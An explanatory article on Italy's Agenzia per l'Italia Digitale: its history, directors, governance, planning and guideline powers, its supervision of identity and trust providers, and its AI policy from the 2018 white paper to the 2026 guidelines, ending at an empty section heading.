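# Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale (AgID): from its founding in 2012 to Italy's AI notifying authority

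## How AgID was created, who oversees it and who has directed it

The Agency for Digital Italy (Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale, AgID) is the Italian government agency that writes technical rules for the digital services of public bodies and drafts a three-year plan for them. Since Law 132 of 2025, it has also been one of Italy's two national authorities for artificial intelligence, alongside the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). AgID is responsible for assessing and monitoring the organisations that check whether AI systems comply with the European Union's AI Act. It answers to the Presidency of the Council (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri), the prime minister's office and its departments.

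### The bodies before AgID

Italy has had a central body for government computing since the 1990s, under four successive names. Legislative decree 39 of 1993, on the information systems of public bodies, led to the first, AIPA (the Authority for Information Technology in Public Administration). Its job was to plan and coordinate the state's computer systems. In 2003 the government replaced it with CNIPA, a "national centre" that worked in the same field but was tied more closely to the innovation minister's policies.

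The next reorganisation, on 1 December 2009, turned CNIPA into DigitPA. It was published in Italy's official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, as *Riorganizzazione del Centro nazionale per l'informatica nella pubblica amministrazione* (2009). DigitPA advised the government, set technical standards, certified digital signatures and ran its own projects. Central government bodies also had to ask for its opinion on any IT contract above €1 million, or above €2 million if the contract went to tender, but they did not have to follow it.

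DigitPA worked under the directives and supervision of the prime minister or a delegated minister, so it was not an independent regulator. But its president served for four years, and the appointment required approval by the whole cabinet and a decree of the President of the Republic. AgID's director would serve a shorter term, and the appointment would need only one politician's signature.

### The decree of June 2012 and the slow start

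Mario Monti's government created AgID with decree-law 83 of 22 June 2012. A decree-law takes effect at once, and parliament then has sixty days to convert it into ordinary law, which it did in August with Law 134. In the original text (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2012), the articles on the agency, 19 to 22, immediately abolished DigitPA and a smaller agency for spreading innovative technologies, which dated from the budget law of December 2005. AgID took over the functions of both, along with those of the department for the digitalisation of public administration inside the Presidency of the Council, so one body now handled both digital policy and technical rule-writing. The review of IT contracts went mostly to Consip, the state's purchasing company.

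AgID took over its predecessors' permanent staff, funds, equipment and legal obligations without any winding-up procedure. Article 22 capped the staff at 150 and ruled out any new cost to the state budget, so the agency had to rely on the resources it inherited. Article 21 gave it a director general, a steering committee of ministries and local government, and a board of auditors. The prime minister or a delegate shared supervision of the agency with the ministers for the economy, public administration, economic development and education.

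The deadlines for setting up the agency were short, and the government missed the important ones. *Agenda digitale italiana*, a dossier that the Italian Senate's staff updated to July 2013, lists them. The government had to appoint a director by 25 August 2012 but did so on 30 October. The statute, which sets the agency's powers and internal rules, was due by 14 December 2012. In May 2013 the economic development minister, Flavio Zanonato, told the Chamber of Deputies that the government had first sent a draft by mistake to the Court of Auditors, which registers government decrees. It had then withdrawn the draft, had the Presidency's budget office examine it and sent it back to the Court.

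A month later the government amended the founding law. Decree-law 69 of 2013 removed the four ministers from the supervision of AgID, leaving only the prime minister or a delegated minister, and simplified the procedure for approving the statute. This was probably an improvement, but it changed the rules while the statute was still awaiting approval. The statute was approved on 8 January 2014, eighteen months after the founding decree and almost thirteen months after the deadline.

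AgID still lacked a board of auditors, which the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2014) named only in August of that year. The decree fixing the agency's staff, money and equipment was due in December 2012, like the statute, but is dated 9 January 2015, according to a later decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2017). On a strict count, it took two and a half years to put in place everything that AgID's founding law had required within six months.

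### What supervision means in practice

AgID's statute, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Approvazione dello Statuto dell'Agenzia per l'Italia digitale* (2014), gives it legal personality under public law and broad formal autonomy over its rules, administration, assets, organisation, accounts and finances. But the statute's next paragraph places the agency under the "direction and supervision" of the prime minister or a delegated minister, and later articles show the extent of that oversight.

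Every January the director general must propose a three-year convention with the government, which the two sides update each year. The convention sets AgID's objectives, required results and funding. The government must also approve the agency's budget, annual accounts and operating rules, and the director must report on its activity every six months. The steering committee, chaired by the Presidency's representative, decides on strategy.

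The statute does not require the director to seek approval for technical work, such as each guideline or opinion AgID gives to a public body. But the director is responsible for carrying out directives from the prime minister or the delegate, and the statute does not exclude any subject from those directives. There is therefore little in the text to stop a government from putting pressure on AgID over a technical decision, though this does not show that any government has done so.

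The prime minister or the delegate also chooses the director, after a public selection, from people with proven qualifications in technological innovation. The term is three years and renewable, but it can end early if the government changes and the new one does not keep the director. Under legislative decree 165 of 2001, certain top state posts lapse ninety days after a new government wins parliament's confidence, and a decree-law of 2006 extended this rule to the heads of agencies. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri applied it to AgID in December 2019.

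### The directors general

Agostino Ragosa, the first director, received a three-year appointment on 30 October 2012. Because AgID's other organs were still missing, he ran it as extraordinary commissioner, and he was still signing in that capacity in April 2014. AgID was supposed to cost nothing extra, but it had inherited unpaid commitments from the Presidency's old department. One of his acts from that April, AgID's *Istituzione di Gruppo di Lavoro interno per la verifica dei residui passivi* (2014), set up a working group to review them. They amounted to about €16 million on the current books and €173 million in older sums, which the state had struck from its accounts but might still owe.

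The financial daily *Il Sole 24 Ore* reported in July 2014 that Ragosa had resigned in June, while Matteo Renzi's new government was replacing the heads of public bodies. According to the article, which the veterinarians' union SIVeMP Veneto reposted on its site, AgID had never been able to work at full capacity and still lacked its steering committee.

Renzi's government chose Alessandra Poggiani, who came from Venice's municipal IT company. Her contract was to run from 31 July 2014 to 30 July 2017, according to AgID's *Relazione del Direttore Generale sull'attività svolta relativamente agli obiettivi assegnati*, but she resigned after eight months, on 30 March 2015. She then stood for the Democratic Party in the regional election in Veneto, as Blitz Quotidiano reported. As she left, she told *Wired* that hiring in public administration was impossible and that the agency was "a department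 of the Presidency of the Council", not even a company. Her description of the agency is legally wrong, because the statute gives AgID its own legal personality, but it reflects fairly well how much the required approvals limit the director's freedom to act.

Antonio Samaritani followed on 30 April 2015 and was the first to complete a three-year term. During his tenure, on 27 March 2017, the government approved AgID's organisation rules, which the statute had required within 45 days. His term had already expired when the minister for public administration notified AgID on 28 June 2018 that his mandate was over. An AgID act from that summer names Francesco Tortorelli, one of the agency's managers, as acting head from 13 July.

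Teresa Alvaro was also appointed for three years, on 7 September 2018 according to a later AgID act, but her mandate lasted only fifteen months. A new government took office in September 2019, and the ninety-day rule ended her mandate on 5 December. The automatic 45-day extension could not run in full because she was due to retire on 1 January. The government then found that neither the statute nor the organisation rules provided for a vacancy at the top. On 31 December, Paola Pisano, the minister for innovation, made Tortorelli acting head again, for routine business only and without extra pay.

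Francesco Paorici, who came from Docomo Digital Italy, took over on 20 January 2020. According to his appointment decree, from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, a commission of experts reduced the field to fifteen candidates, and the minister called five of them to two days of interviews before choosing him. He kept the post after a change of government, when the new innovation minister confirmed him on 20 April 2021, according to an AgID act. His term ended in January 2023, and he stayed on under the 45-day extension.

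Mario Nobile succeeded him in March 2023. According to AgID (2023), a committee of three experts shortlisted four of the 80 candidates. Alessio Butti, the under-secretary responsible for digital policy, had appointed the committee and made the final choice. Nobile was still in office in November 2026. A three-year term from March 2023 would have ended in the spring of 2026, and the automatic extension lasts at most 45 days, which implies that his term was renewed. He is the longest-serving director AgID has had.

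Before him, AgID had five directors and two periods of acting leadership in little more than ten years, and only Samaritani and Paorici completed a term. The IT industry was already complaining in March 2015, when the trade paper CorCom (2015) quoted the president of Assintel, an association of IT companies, as "speechless" at what had happened to "AgID, alias DigitPA, alias Cnipa". In his view, constant organisational and political changes had made it impossible to plan digital policies, let alone finish them. He gave the example of a joint observatory on digital skills that Assintel and AgID had built up. Work on it stopped with what he called the removal of Ragosa, and relations with Poggiani had recovered only slowly. Poggiani also resigned before the end of that month.

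Poggiani replied, in the resignation notice from AgID (2015), that the agency had done a great deal in a short time. It had become operational, agreed a measurable work plan up to 2020, introduced electronic invoicing and started the national digital identity system. Both accounts can be true, because large projects with a legal mandate went ahead whoever was in charge, while cooperation that depended on personal contacts broke off. The effect of the turnover is also hard to separate from that of the slow set-up. When Ragosa resigned in June 2014, AgID had had a statute for only five months and still lacked its board of auditors, and the decree fixing its staff and funding came less than three months before Poggiani's resignation.

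A second complaint, also from 2015, concerned how governments choose directors. Assintel (2015) circulated a text in which ANORC, an association of specialists in digital record-keeping, objected that the latest call for candidates did not state the selection criteria and mentioned only the authority's discretion to choose the most suitable person. ANORC wanted a selection that was not left to politicians alone. The procedure has since become more orderly, with expert committees and shortlists. A later notice from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri sets out requirements, but it still leaves the choice to the under-secretary's discretion, in nearly the same words as the earlier call.

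### The bodies around AgID

AgID has always shared responsibility for digital policy. The 2014 statute already required it to work with a ministerial steering group for the digital agenda, a government commissioner, and a commission for the public administration's shared network. The review of IT contracts had gone to Consip in 2012, but the statute returned part of it to AgID, which issues optional opinions based on Consip's preparatory work.

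In September 2016 the government added the Digital Transformation Team, a temporary group of technologists under Diego Piacentini, an Amazon executive on leave. After two years the team published a report on its work and recommended a permanent model of digital governance, including a review of AgID's responsibilities and tasks. The team argued that digitalisation is first of all a political and cultural change, and a change in how offices work, so the Presidency of the Council (the prime minister's office) "must lead". A technical agency can write a standard, but it has no authority to make a reluctant ministry reorganise itself. The prime minister's office has at least some, which is also the best answer to critics who see only duplication in the arrangement that followed.

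In 2012 the government moved the functions of the Presidency's digital department into AgID. The Presidency created a new Department for Digital Transformation in 2019, and AgID remained alongside it as the technical body. In September 2019 Pisano received both responsibility for digital policy and the prime minister's powers over AgID. Since then, the politician responsible for digital policy has also supervised the agency, which makes coordination easier but gives AgID less distance from the government of the day.

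AgID next lost its cybersecurity functions, which under the statute included setting technical rules on computer security and running the public administration's emergency response team for cyberattacks. The government created ACN and transferred these functions to it through decree-law 82 of 14 June 2021, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di cybersicurezza* (2021). ACN did not begin to manage the qualification of cloud services for public bodies, previously AgID's task, until 19 January 2023, according to the Dipartimento per la Trasformazione Digitale's newsletter *PA digitale 2026* (2023).

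This division of labour is less simple in practice for a town council. To move its services to the cloud, a council follows AgID's technical rules, buys from an ACN-qualified supplier, and applies to the Department for Digital Transformation for European recovery money.

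## The instruments AgID uses to steer public administration

Article 14-bis of the Digital Administration Code (CAD), Italy's basic law on digital public administration, lists AgID's tasks. According to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, Legislative Decree 179 of 2016 added the article to the Code. The 2026 decree on AgID's role in AI has the same number by coincidence.

AgID drafts the three-year plan for public computing and checks whether public bodies carry it out. It issues guidelines with the technical rules needed to apply the Code. It supervises the companies that provide digital identities, certified email and qualified electronic signatures, and it can fine them. Central government bodies must ask for its opinion on large IT contracts, as they once asked DigitPA. It also answers public bodies' questions about what the Code means, as it told parliament (AgID, 2024).

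These powers differ greatly in strength. AgID can remove an electronic-signature company from the official list, but a ministry can still sign a contract that AgID has advised against.

### The three-year plan

The three-year plan (Piano triennale per l'informatica nella pubblica amministrazione) sets digital objectives for public bodies and lists the main work to be done on their information systems. AgID writes it under article 14-bis, partly from data the bodies supply. The prime minister or a delegated minister must approve it by 30 September each year.

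The decree approving the latest version, the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *DPCM di approvazione del Piano Triennale 2024 2026 Aggiornamento 2026* (2025), shows how the plan is prepared and approved. In early May 2025 AgID began discussing the text with twelve bodies, including the Department for Digital Transformation, ACN, the economy ministry, the pensions institute, the statistics office and the associations that represent towns and provinces. AgID's director sent the finished text to the Department on 7 August, the under-secretary, Alessio Butti, signed the decree on 4 September, and AgID put the plan online on 22 October. All twelve bodies belong to the public sector or represent parts of it, so the decree records no formal role for the companies that build public IT systems or the people who use them.

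The plan is aimed at the bodies that the Code covers, mainly public administrations, from ministries to schools and town councils, but also companies under public control and operators of public services. Each chapter states objectives and expected results, with a target for each year, and then lists dated actions for AgID, other national bodies and the administrations. The latest version also offers 22 practical tools, according to AgID's *Online l'aggiornamento 2026 del Piano Triennale per l'informatica nella PA* (2025). The tools in AgID's *Piano triennale per l'informatica nella Pubblica Amministrazione 2024-2026* include a model for managing AI projects and a set of standard administrative procedures that an office can copy.

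The approval decree also gives the dates of all the earlier editions:

| Edition | Approved | Compared with the start of its first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 31 May 2017 | five months after |
| 2019–2021 | 21 February 2019 | seven weeks after |
| 2020–2022 | 17 July 2020 | six and a half months after |
| 2021–2023 | 24 February 2022 | almost fourteen months after |
| 2022–2024 | 22 December 2022 | almost twelve months after |
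| 2024–2026 | 12 January 2024 | eleven days after |
| 2025 update | 3 December 2024 | four weeks before |
| 2026 update | 4 September 2025 | almost four months before |

The 30 September deadline seems most likely to mean that the plan should be ready before the year it covers. If so, the government first met it with the 2026 update. It approved the 2021–2023 plan when 2021 was already over, and no edition began in 2018 or 2023. It is unclear from the dates whether AgID delivered late or the government was slow to sign. The delays probably did less harm than they appear to in the table, because the editions overlap. In 2021, for example, public bodies could still work from the 2020–2022 plan. But they had little or no notice of new targets, and could not act on any set for a year that had already ended.

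AgID also receives its own objectives late. Each year the government issues a directive setting the agency's priorities. The same decree lists the directives for 2020 to 2025, and the one issued earliest in the year is dated 19 March. The 2023 directive is dated 19 September, which left AgID little more than three months to pursue that year's priorities.

An objective in the national plan has no effect until an office turns it into its own work. Rivolta d'Adda, a town in the province of Cremona, has done this in its local edition, the *Piano triennale per l'informatica nella Pubblica Amministrazione*. The first chapter covers organisation and change management, starting with the officer for the digital transition, whom the Code requires every administration to appoint. The document marks the town's own lines of action and has a section on objectives and total planned spending. Its cover carries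 the name and address of ConsorzioIT, a company in nearby Crema, so the town seems to have relied on outside help even to write the plan. This is understandable for a small council, but it suggests that its own staff can do only a limited amount.

### How AgID makes technical guidelines

AgID has more freedom over its guidelines than over the plan. Until the end of 2017, the government issued technical rules under the Code by decree. A reform that took effect in January 2018 allowed AgID to adopt them itself. Normattiva's *Codice dell'amministrazione digitale* (2005), the official text of the Code, now defines guidelines as technical and steering rules that AgID adopts under the procedure in article 71.

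AgID's *Regolamento per l'adozione di Linee Guida per l'attuazione del Codice dell'Amministrazione Digitale* (2018) sets out the procedure. By 28 February each year, the director general adopts a list of the guidelines to be written or revised, with a responsible official and a timetable for each. The official proposes a working group, which the director general appoints. It can include people from other administrations, trade and professional associations, and universities.

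Once the working group has a final draft, AgID opens a public consultation of up to 30 days. Anyone can read the draft without logging in, but commenters must identify themselves, and AgID keeps a record of their comments. The group then decides which comments to accept. The regulation does not require it to publish its reasons, so a company or citizen whose comment it rejects may never learn why.

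After the consultation, the director asks for opinions from the administrations concerned, the data protection authority and the Unified Conference, where the state meets the regions and local authorities. The group may revise the draft in response. The director then adopts the guidelines, without needing a minister's signature, and they take effect the day after AgID publishes them on its website.

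AgID does not always have to follow this whole procedure. The requirement to seek opinions applies to guidelines under article 71, but the regulation does not extend it to those that AgID issues under other laws or as part of its general functions. The director may also order a different procedure for "particular and reasoned needs", which the regulation does not define. This flexibility helps when technology changes quickly, but it makes the safeguards depend partly on the director, whose job depends on the government.

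### How far the guidelines and the plan bind public bodies

Some of AgID's guidelines are closer to regulations than to advice. Those with technical rules include a detailed annex that public bodies must apply. Others set general rules and leave the details to each administration, and AgID can also issue operational guidance. The Council of State, which advises the government on draft decrees and is Italy's highest administrative court, concluded in opinion 2122 of October 2017 that guidelines under article 71 are binding on everyone they concern, and that people can challenge them before the administrative courts.

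For several years AgID had few means of enforcing them against a public body. In 2021, decree-law 77 added article 18-bis to the Code, allowing AgID to investigate breaches of the Code, the guidelines and the three-year plan. It can do so on its own initiative or after a complaint to the digital ombudsman, an office within the agency. If AgID confirms a breach, it gives the public body a deadline to correct it. AgID can also report the breach to the office responsible for disciplinary action and publish its findings.

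Public bodies risk fines of €10,000 to €100,000 only for certain breaches, such as withholding data from AgID or failing to accept digital identity for online services. Falling behind on most of the plan's objectives does not carry a fine. This seems reasonable, since a fine would take money from an office that lacks the means to modernise, but it leaves AgID relying mostly on deadlines and publicity.

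### Supervision of identity and trust service providers

AgID's powers over private companies are stronger, and this part of its work most resembles the supervision of AI. The government later cited the agency's existing functions when giving it a role in that supervision. AgID oversees two main groups of companies. The first issues credentials for SPID, the public digital identity system that people use to log in to the tax agency, the pensions institute and many other services. The second, known as "qualified trust service providers", supplies services such as electronic signatures with the same legal effect as handwritten ones.

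The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation on electronic identification sets the rules for trust services. A company that wants qualified status first pays an independent conformity assessment body to audit its service. It then sends the audit report to AgID, which checks whether the company and its service meet the regulation's requirements. If AgID doesn't finish within three months, it must explain the delay and say when it will decide. If the requirements are met, AgID grants the status and the company is added to Italy's public "trusted list". The company cannot offer the service as qualified before then.

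The provider must then have a new audit at least every 24 months, at its own expense, and send AgID the report within three working days of receiving it. AgID can also audit the provider or order an audit at any time. If the provider does not correct a failing within the time allowed, AgID can withdraw its qualified status.

Private auditors therefore do much of the detailed inspection, and AgID has to judge their reports. Accredia, Italy's national accreditation body, decides who is competent to be an auditor. AgID's later role is different, because a notifying authority under the AI Act has to assess and monitor the auditors themselves.

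SPID works in a similar way but under Italian rules. A company applies to AgID for accreditation, signs an agreement with it and enters the SPID register. It can then identify users and issue credentials under AgID's supervision. AgID will have a comparable role in IT-Wallet, the system for keeping official documents on a phone. The state provides a public wallet, and private companies can offer their own only after AgID has accredited them, according to the rules quoted by the data protection authority (Garante Privacy, 2025).

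Under Article 32-bis of the Code, AgID's director can fine identity providers and qualified trust service providers between €40,000 and €400,000, depending on the seriousness of the breach and the harm to users. Parliament raised both figures tenfold in 2020. For a serious breach, such as one that puts many users' rights at risk, AgID also removes the provider from the list and can bar it from returning for up to two years. If a service breaks down, or the provider fails to report a breakdown in time, AgID orders it to restore the service or notify those affected. If this happens again within two years, AgID removes the provider from the list.

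Removal is a severe penalty for a company whose business depends on being on the list. It is also hard to use against a large identity provider, because the provider's customers would suddenly lose access to public services. AgID probably has to rely on warnings and fines against such providers.

### What has changed in public services

Italy was far behind in the use of online public services when AgID began work on the first plan. A parliamentary inquiry from that period, published on Docs Italia, found that only 24% of residents had used them, compared with 66% in France. Poor public services were only part of the reason, because many Italians did not use the internet for transactions of any kind. The same inquiry reported that 26% of people in Italy bought goods or services online, against an EU average of 53%. AgID could do little about low internet use of this kind by setting technical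 standards.

SPID has since become part of everyday life for a large share of the population, but AgID deserves only part of the credit. It wrote the technical rules and accredited the providers, such as the postal operator Poste Italiane, which identified users and issued their credentials. Much of the demand came from decree-law 76 of 2020, which required public bodies to accept SPID or the electronic identity card for their online services and to phase out their own passwords. The number of SPID identities is also an imperfect measure of success because it is higher than the number of users. Sky TG24's *SPID e IT-Wallet, nuove regole in arrivo* (2026) explains that one person can currently hold several identities from different providers.

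Document management is a better test of AgID's own influence, because the agency sets the rules and other public offices have to apply them. Its guidelines on electronic documents, fully in force since January 2022, require each administration, among other things, to publish a manual explaining how it registers, manages and stores its files. In March 2023 Key4biz reported on a survey by the record-keeping association ANORC, with a headline saying that 88% of public bodies did not comply with the guidelines. ANORC's members have a professional interest in finding such gaps, and the figure could include anything from a missing manual to a serious failure. Even so, if most offices had not fully applied the guidelines after more than a year, the guidelines were not working as intended.

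AgID responded in the 2026 update of the plan, which adds new actions on document management and, for the first time, monitoring of how offices carry them out. By then AgID's detailed guidelines had been in force for almost four years, and it had had no regular way to check who followed them.

Parliament has recently looked at the same problem. In October 2025 a joint parliamentary committee discussed the results of an inquiry into six subjects, including digital identity, the monitoring of public bodies' performance and the possible need to revise the Code (Camera dei deputati, 2025). The contents list of the inquiry's report shows about two pages on monitoring and about twenty on digital infrastructure (Camera dei deputati). Page counts are a crude measure, but these fit a general pattern in which building systems gets more attention than checking whether offices use them.

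### The revision of the Code in November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to a revised Code, under a simplification law from the previous year. It is the first reform of its kind in more than twenty years, according to NT+ Edilizia & Territorio's *Professionisti, obbligo di comunicazioni digitali nei rapporti con la Pa* (2026). The revised Code has not yet received final approval, so the existing rules still apply.

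The draft would limit each person to one SPID identity for personal use, but allow several for professional use. Before issuing credentials, providers would have to check the national population register for any SPID identity the applicant already had. For the highest security level, they would have to identify the applicant in person. Sky TG24 reports that the government wants to make it harder for fraudsters to open an identity in someone else's name.

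Licata (2026), in *CAD, approvate le novità su Spid, IT-Wallet e cybersicurezza*, describes further changes: better data exchange between public bodies through a national platform, a new article on cloud services and a stronger role for ACN in security. None of these measures changes AgID's list of tasks in article 14-bis. But if the new SPID rules become law, AgID will have to ensure that every identity provider changes how it checks applicants, including existing users who want to move to the highest level.

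## AgID's work on AI from the 2018 white paper to the guidelines of 2025 and 2026

AgID took up artificial intelligence in 2017, years before the EU had a law on the subject. It first gathered experts and asked them what public offices could do with the technology. It adopted its final guidelines on bringing AI into public administration only in November 2026.

### The AI Task Force

In April 2017 AgID invited universities, research institutes and other experts to join a task force on AI in public services. According to Romeo (2017), in *Intelligenza artificiale, l'Agid cerca cervelli (umani) per progettare servizi della Pa*, the group was to report on the main uses of AI in services for citizens, map the leading centres of expertise abroad, find out what Italian administrations were already doing, and study the social effects.

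The Task Force first met on 7 September 2017 at Palazzo Chigi, the prime minister's official seat. According to AgID's press release *Al via i lavori della task force* (2017), thirty people from universities, international organisations, companies and start-ups would lead the work, and an online community would collect ideas from everyone else. AgID wanted the Task Force to consider the ethical and social consequences of both using AI and failing to use it.

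The thirty included Maria Chiara Carrozza, a roboticist and former education minister, and Juan Carlos De Martin of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society in Turin. AgID paid De Martin's centre to follow the meetings and work with the agency's staff to turn the results into a white paper. The Nexa Center gives its fee as €34,400.

AgID had promised the white paper by December 2017 but opened a draft to public consultation only on 13 February 2018. For four weeks anyone could comment on individual paragraphs, post in a forum, send an email or fill in a form, and the Task Force received more than 100 contributions. AgID presented the finished text in Rome on 21 March, nine days after the consultation closed (AgID, 2018). The Task Force accepted many of the suggestions but had little time after the consultation to make fundamental changes.

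### What the Task Force argued

AgID's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence at the service of citizens* (2018) sets out nine "challenges": ethics, technology, skills, data, legal context, support for offices during the change, inequality, measuring impact, and the "human being", which covers how people understand and imagine AI.

On ethics, the Task Force started from the principle that AI must serve people. It thought talk of efficiency and tax cuts could be misleading, because a sound system needs spending on maintenance, checks and training for as long as an office uses it. It also feared that officials would blame algorithms for their own mistakes. In a fictional scenario about daily life with AI, a hospital refuses to operate on a cancer patient because software puts his chance of recovery below 30% and rates the operation as too costly. Such an example is unusual in a document meant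 to encourage the use of AI, and its inclusion is to AgID's credit.

The section on data explains how a system that learns from past records repeats the errors in them. Its example is crime-prevention software whose historical data exaggerated ethnic differences. The Task Force wanted offices to improve their data at the source and to give everyone who develops public services equal access to it. It also asked, but did not answer, whether an office may act on new information it has derived from data collected for another purpose.

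The Task Force wanted skills training for public employees at every level. It noted that public offices could not match private salaries for specialists but also should not become dependent on their suppliers.

The white paper is least conclusive on liability. A designer can be held liable for a design defect, but the Task Force doubted that the designer should also answer for harm caused by inadequate training data, and it left open whether the owner, the user or the public body should be liable. It was firmer that an office must be able to justify the whole of an administrative decision, including any part that AI processed, and that citizens must be able to follow how the system reached its result. On this point it could cite a 2017 judgment in which the regional administrative court for Lazio recognised a right of access to an algorithm used by an administration.

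The white paper ends with ten recommendations, which AgID's *Recommendations* reproduces. They include a national platform for sharing data and testing systems, open language resources for Italian, and an investment plan for public bodies. The list has no deadlines or budget, and for most items it is unclear which office should act.

### What became of the recommendations

Circumstances made the white paper's recommendations difficult to carry out. Antonio Samaritani, the director who had launched the Task Force, lost his post three months after the white paper appeared. Outside AgID, a group of experts at the economic development ministry (MISE) worked on a national strategy. By May 2019, MISE's *Proposte per una Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019) was in its fifth draft and ran to 83 pages.

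The white paper recommended a national competence centre to help public bodies introduce AI and measure its social and economic effects. The closest match in the 2025 update of the three-year plan is a regional competence centre for AI in public administration, which AgID lists among the practical tools.

The Task Force also wanted training for public employees and a certification scheme for AI professionals. AgID now holds training sessions for administrations, companies, universities and citizens, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's overview of its work in the field. These sessions don't provide the certification, which would have helped offices without their own specialists judge whom to hire.

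AgID took more than eight years to issue guidelines on security in the use of AI. Its guidelines of November 2026 cover cybersecurity, but by then the government had moved most of AgID's security functions to the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN).

The white paper's most radical proposal was that public bodies should publish the intermediate results of AI systems that process their data, such as the parameters of neural networks, so that outsiders could reproduce and check the process. Law 132 of 2025 is much weaker on this point, as it requires traceable processes and leaves the final decision to a person. This may be more realistic, because an office that might have trained its own small model in 2018 would probably now buy access to a large commercial one, and suppliers often keep the parameters secret.

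### The national strategy and the AI chapter of the three-year plan

AgID and the Department for Digital Transformation prepared the Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024–2026, published in mid-2024. The strategy groups its actions under research, public administration, companies and training, and includes a monitoring system. Under Law 132, the Department now drafts the strategy with support from AgID and ACN, and the government must revise it every two years. In June 2026 Mario Nobile, AgID's director, announced a new strategy for that year, according to Zazoom's *Nel 2026 nuova strategia AI ora la priorità è adottarla nella Pa* (2026). He said the priority was now to bring AI into public bodies and companies.

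The three-year plan turns the strategy into tasks for public offices. Its fifth chapter gives them operational guidance, examples and ten practical principles. In slides from December 2025, AgID (2025) summarised the objectives as greater awareness of AI among public bodies, suitable data, personalised services, automated processes and better predictions to support decisions.

The plan also sets targets of 150 AI project launches for 2025 and 400 for 2026. These are modest for a country with almost 8,000 town councils, and they measure activity more than benefit. A pilot that an office abandons after a month counts as much towards the 400 as a service that thousands of people use every day. The Task Force had asked for the effects on citizens' lives and on the work of offices to be measured regularly, which would be harder but much more useful.

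### The guidelines on adopting, developing and buying AI

The plan required AgID to write guidelines on three activities, and AgID has dealt with them at different speeds.

| Guidelines | Draft | Public consultation | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting AI | Resolution 17/2025 | 18 February to 20 March 2025 | Resolution 169 of 9 November 2026 |
| Developing AI | Resolution 43/2026 | 12 March to 11 April 2026 | Apparently still a draft |
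| Buying AI | Resolution 43/2026 | 12 March to 11 April 2026 | Apparently still a draft |

In its February 2025 press release, *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), AgID described the guidelines as "adopted" by resolution 17, which can mislead because the agency was only opening a draft to comments. The final version came almost 21 months later (Maci, 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA, ecco le linee guida AgID*). It went through the full procedure under article 71 of the Code, so it binds public bodies in the same way as AgID's other technical guidelines. By convention, these guidelines use "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations from which an office can depart for good reason.

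The adoption guidelines mainly concern how a public body organises itself. Cinzia Sapia of Minsait, an IT company, describes the main steps in *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA* (2026). Each body needs an AI strategy consistent with its PIAO, the integrated plan that sets out its objectives, organisation and staffing. Its digital transition officer coordinates the strategy. The body then repeatedly plans, acts, checks the results and corrects what went wrong, in line with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations. Sapia also stresses the role of technology partners in keeping services running. Her company sells to public administrations, so she has an interest in that point.

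Within this cycle the body must classify the risks of its AI systems and train all its employees, and it remains responsible for every decision, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA le Linee guida AgID* (2026). It must also look after its data quality and system security.

The separate texts on developing and buying AI matter because the AI Act treats the two activities differently. A body that builds an AI system and uses it under its own name is a "provider" and has heavier obligations than a "deployer", which uses someone else's system. In slides for a March 2025 webinar, AgID explained these roles and set out the life cycle of an AI system, from data and training to testing and monitoring (AgID, 2025). A body that develops its own AI has to manage all of these stages itself, while one that buys AI has to get enough information from the supplier to know that they have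 been managed.

AgID's draft procurement guidelines, *Linee guida per il procurement di Intelligenza Artificiale nella Pubblica Amministrazione* (2026), cover every part of an application or infrastructure that uses AI, even if the AI only supports the main function. A council renewing accounting software that includes an AI assistant would therefore have to consider them. The draft concentrates on legal compliance and on how a purchase affects the organisation.

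AgID plans to accompany the 2026 texts with "tools", separate documents that help offices apply them. It intends to update the tools periodically as law and technology change, according to its *Bozza degli strumenti a supporto dell'applicazione delle linee guida per l'IA*. This seems wise, given that the main text was delayed by almost 21 months. The tools do not replace the guidelines, so an office should not read every suggestion in the tools as a duty.

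Some public bodies wrote their own guidelines before AgID finished the national ones. The Comune di Alcamo, a town government in western Sicily, prepared its *Linee guida per l'adozione e l'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), with five operational annexes, in April, seven months before AgID finished. Towns that did the same now have to compare their rules with the national text.

### An example: a chatbot for residents

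Suppose a town council wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about its services. AgID's documents and the AI Act together suggest roughly the following steps.

The council first identifies the problem it wants to solve. The Task Force warned in 2018 that AI "is not always a panacea". The council could review a month of phone calls and emails to see what people ask. If most people ask when the council collects glass and paper, a clearer web page may be enough. If the questions are varied and arrive outside office hours, a chatbot makes more sense. The officer for the digital transition then adds the project to the council's AI strategy, with a measurable goal such as shorter waiting times.

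The next step is to assess the risk. The AI Act places light obligations on a chatbot that only provides information, mainly that people must know they are dealing with a machine. If the council later let it assess who qualifies for income support, it would become a high-risk system under much stricter rules. The council should state in writing at the start that the chatbot may only provide information, because a supplier could add eligibility assessment in an ordinary software update.

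Someone then has to check the council regulations, forms and web pages the chatbot will draw on, because it will present a deadline that expired two years ago as current if nobody has removed it. Residents will also type in tax codes and health details, whether or not the chatbot asks for them, so the council has to assess the data protection risks before the launch.

Most councils would buy the chatbot. The Task Force advised offices to compare the solutions on the market before a tender and to define their requirements precisely. If the service runs in the cloud, the council needs a supplier that ACN has qualified. The contract should also let the council move its data and conversation records to another company, because AgID wants public bodies to remain independent of their suppliers.

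Before launching the full service, the council runs a small pilot, perhaps on waste collection alone, and employees check the chatbot's answers. The council also trains its staff, including those who will take over when the chatbot fails. After the launch, the chatbot can explain how to apply for a permit, but an official still has to grant or refuse it.

Monitoring means reading a sample of conversations, recording the wrong answers and comparing the results with the original goal. Usage figures are not enough for this. The white paper praised Borbot, a chatbot at the Royal Palace of Caserta, for handling an average of 20,000 interactions a month, but that figure does not measure how many visitors received a correct answer. If the results are poor, the council corrects the system or closes it.

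All of this is reasonable, but it is a lot of work for a small town like Rivolta d'Adda. A council that size may be wise to share a chatbot with its neighbours or do without one.

### How far public bodies have come

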